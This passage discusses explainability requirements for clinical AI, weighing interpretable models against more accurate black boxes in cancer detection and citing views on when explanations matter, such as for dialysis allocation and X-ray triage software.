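Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure for a particular product, such as whether an interpretable model is less accurate, whether an explanation is faithful, and whether it helps doctors reject wrong predictions. The answers will differ between tasks, which is a good reason not to impose one rule on all clinical AI. Cinà and colleagues, for instance, see little need to explain software that speeds up image reconstruction, but more need to explain a tool that predicts complications. They doubt that explanation methods are mature enough for hard requirements, and suggest letting developers choose a method as long as they justify the choice.

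Stan and colleagues ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or healthcare organisation to understand and do. Any requirement would have to specify this for each task. A surgeon planning a biopsy needs a location, while a doctor staging a tumour may need its size, and the same heat map is unlikely to serve both.

Better evidence would not settle how much accuracy to give up for reasons people can understand. Suppose a black box finds 90 of 100 cancers and an interpretable model finds 87. A patient might value being able to question the diagnosis, but the interpretable model would miss three more cancers. Babic and colleagues put accuracy first when the aim is to find disease.

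They make an exception for software that allocates scarce dialysis machines, where they would accept some loss of accuracy so that everyone can know the rules in advance. The exception is reasonable because some patients will go without a machine however accurate the software is, and they have a claim to know why others came first. Triage software for X-rays raises both issues because it looks for disease but also allocates radiologists' time. A patient with a collapsed lung whose X-ray waited at the bottom of the list could fairly ask why.
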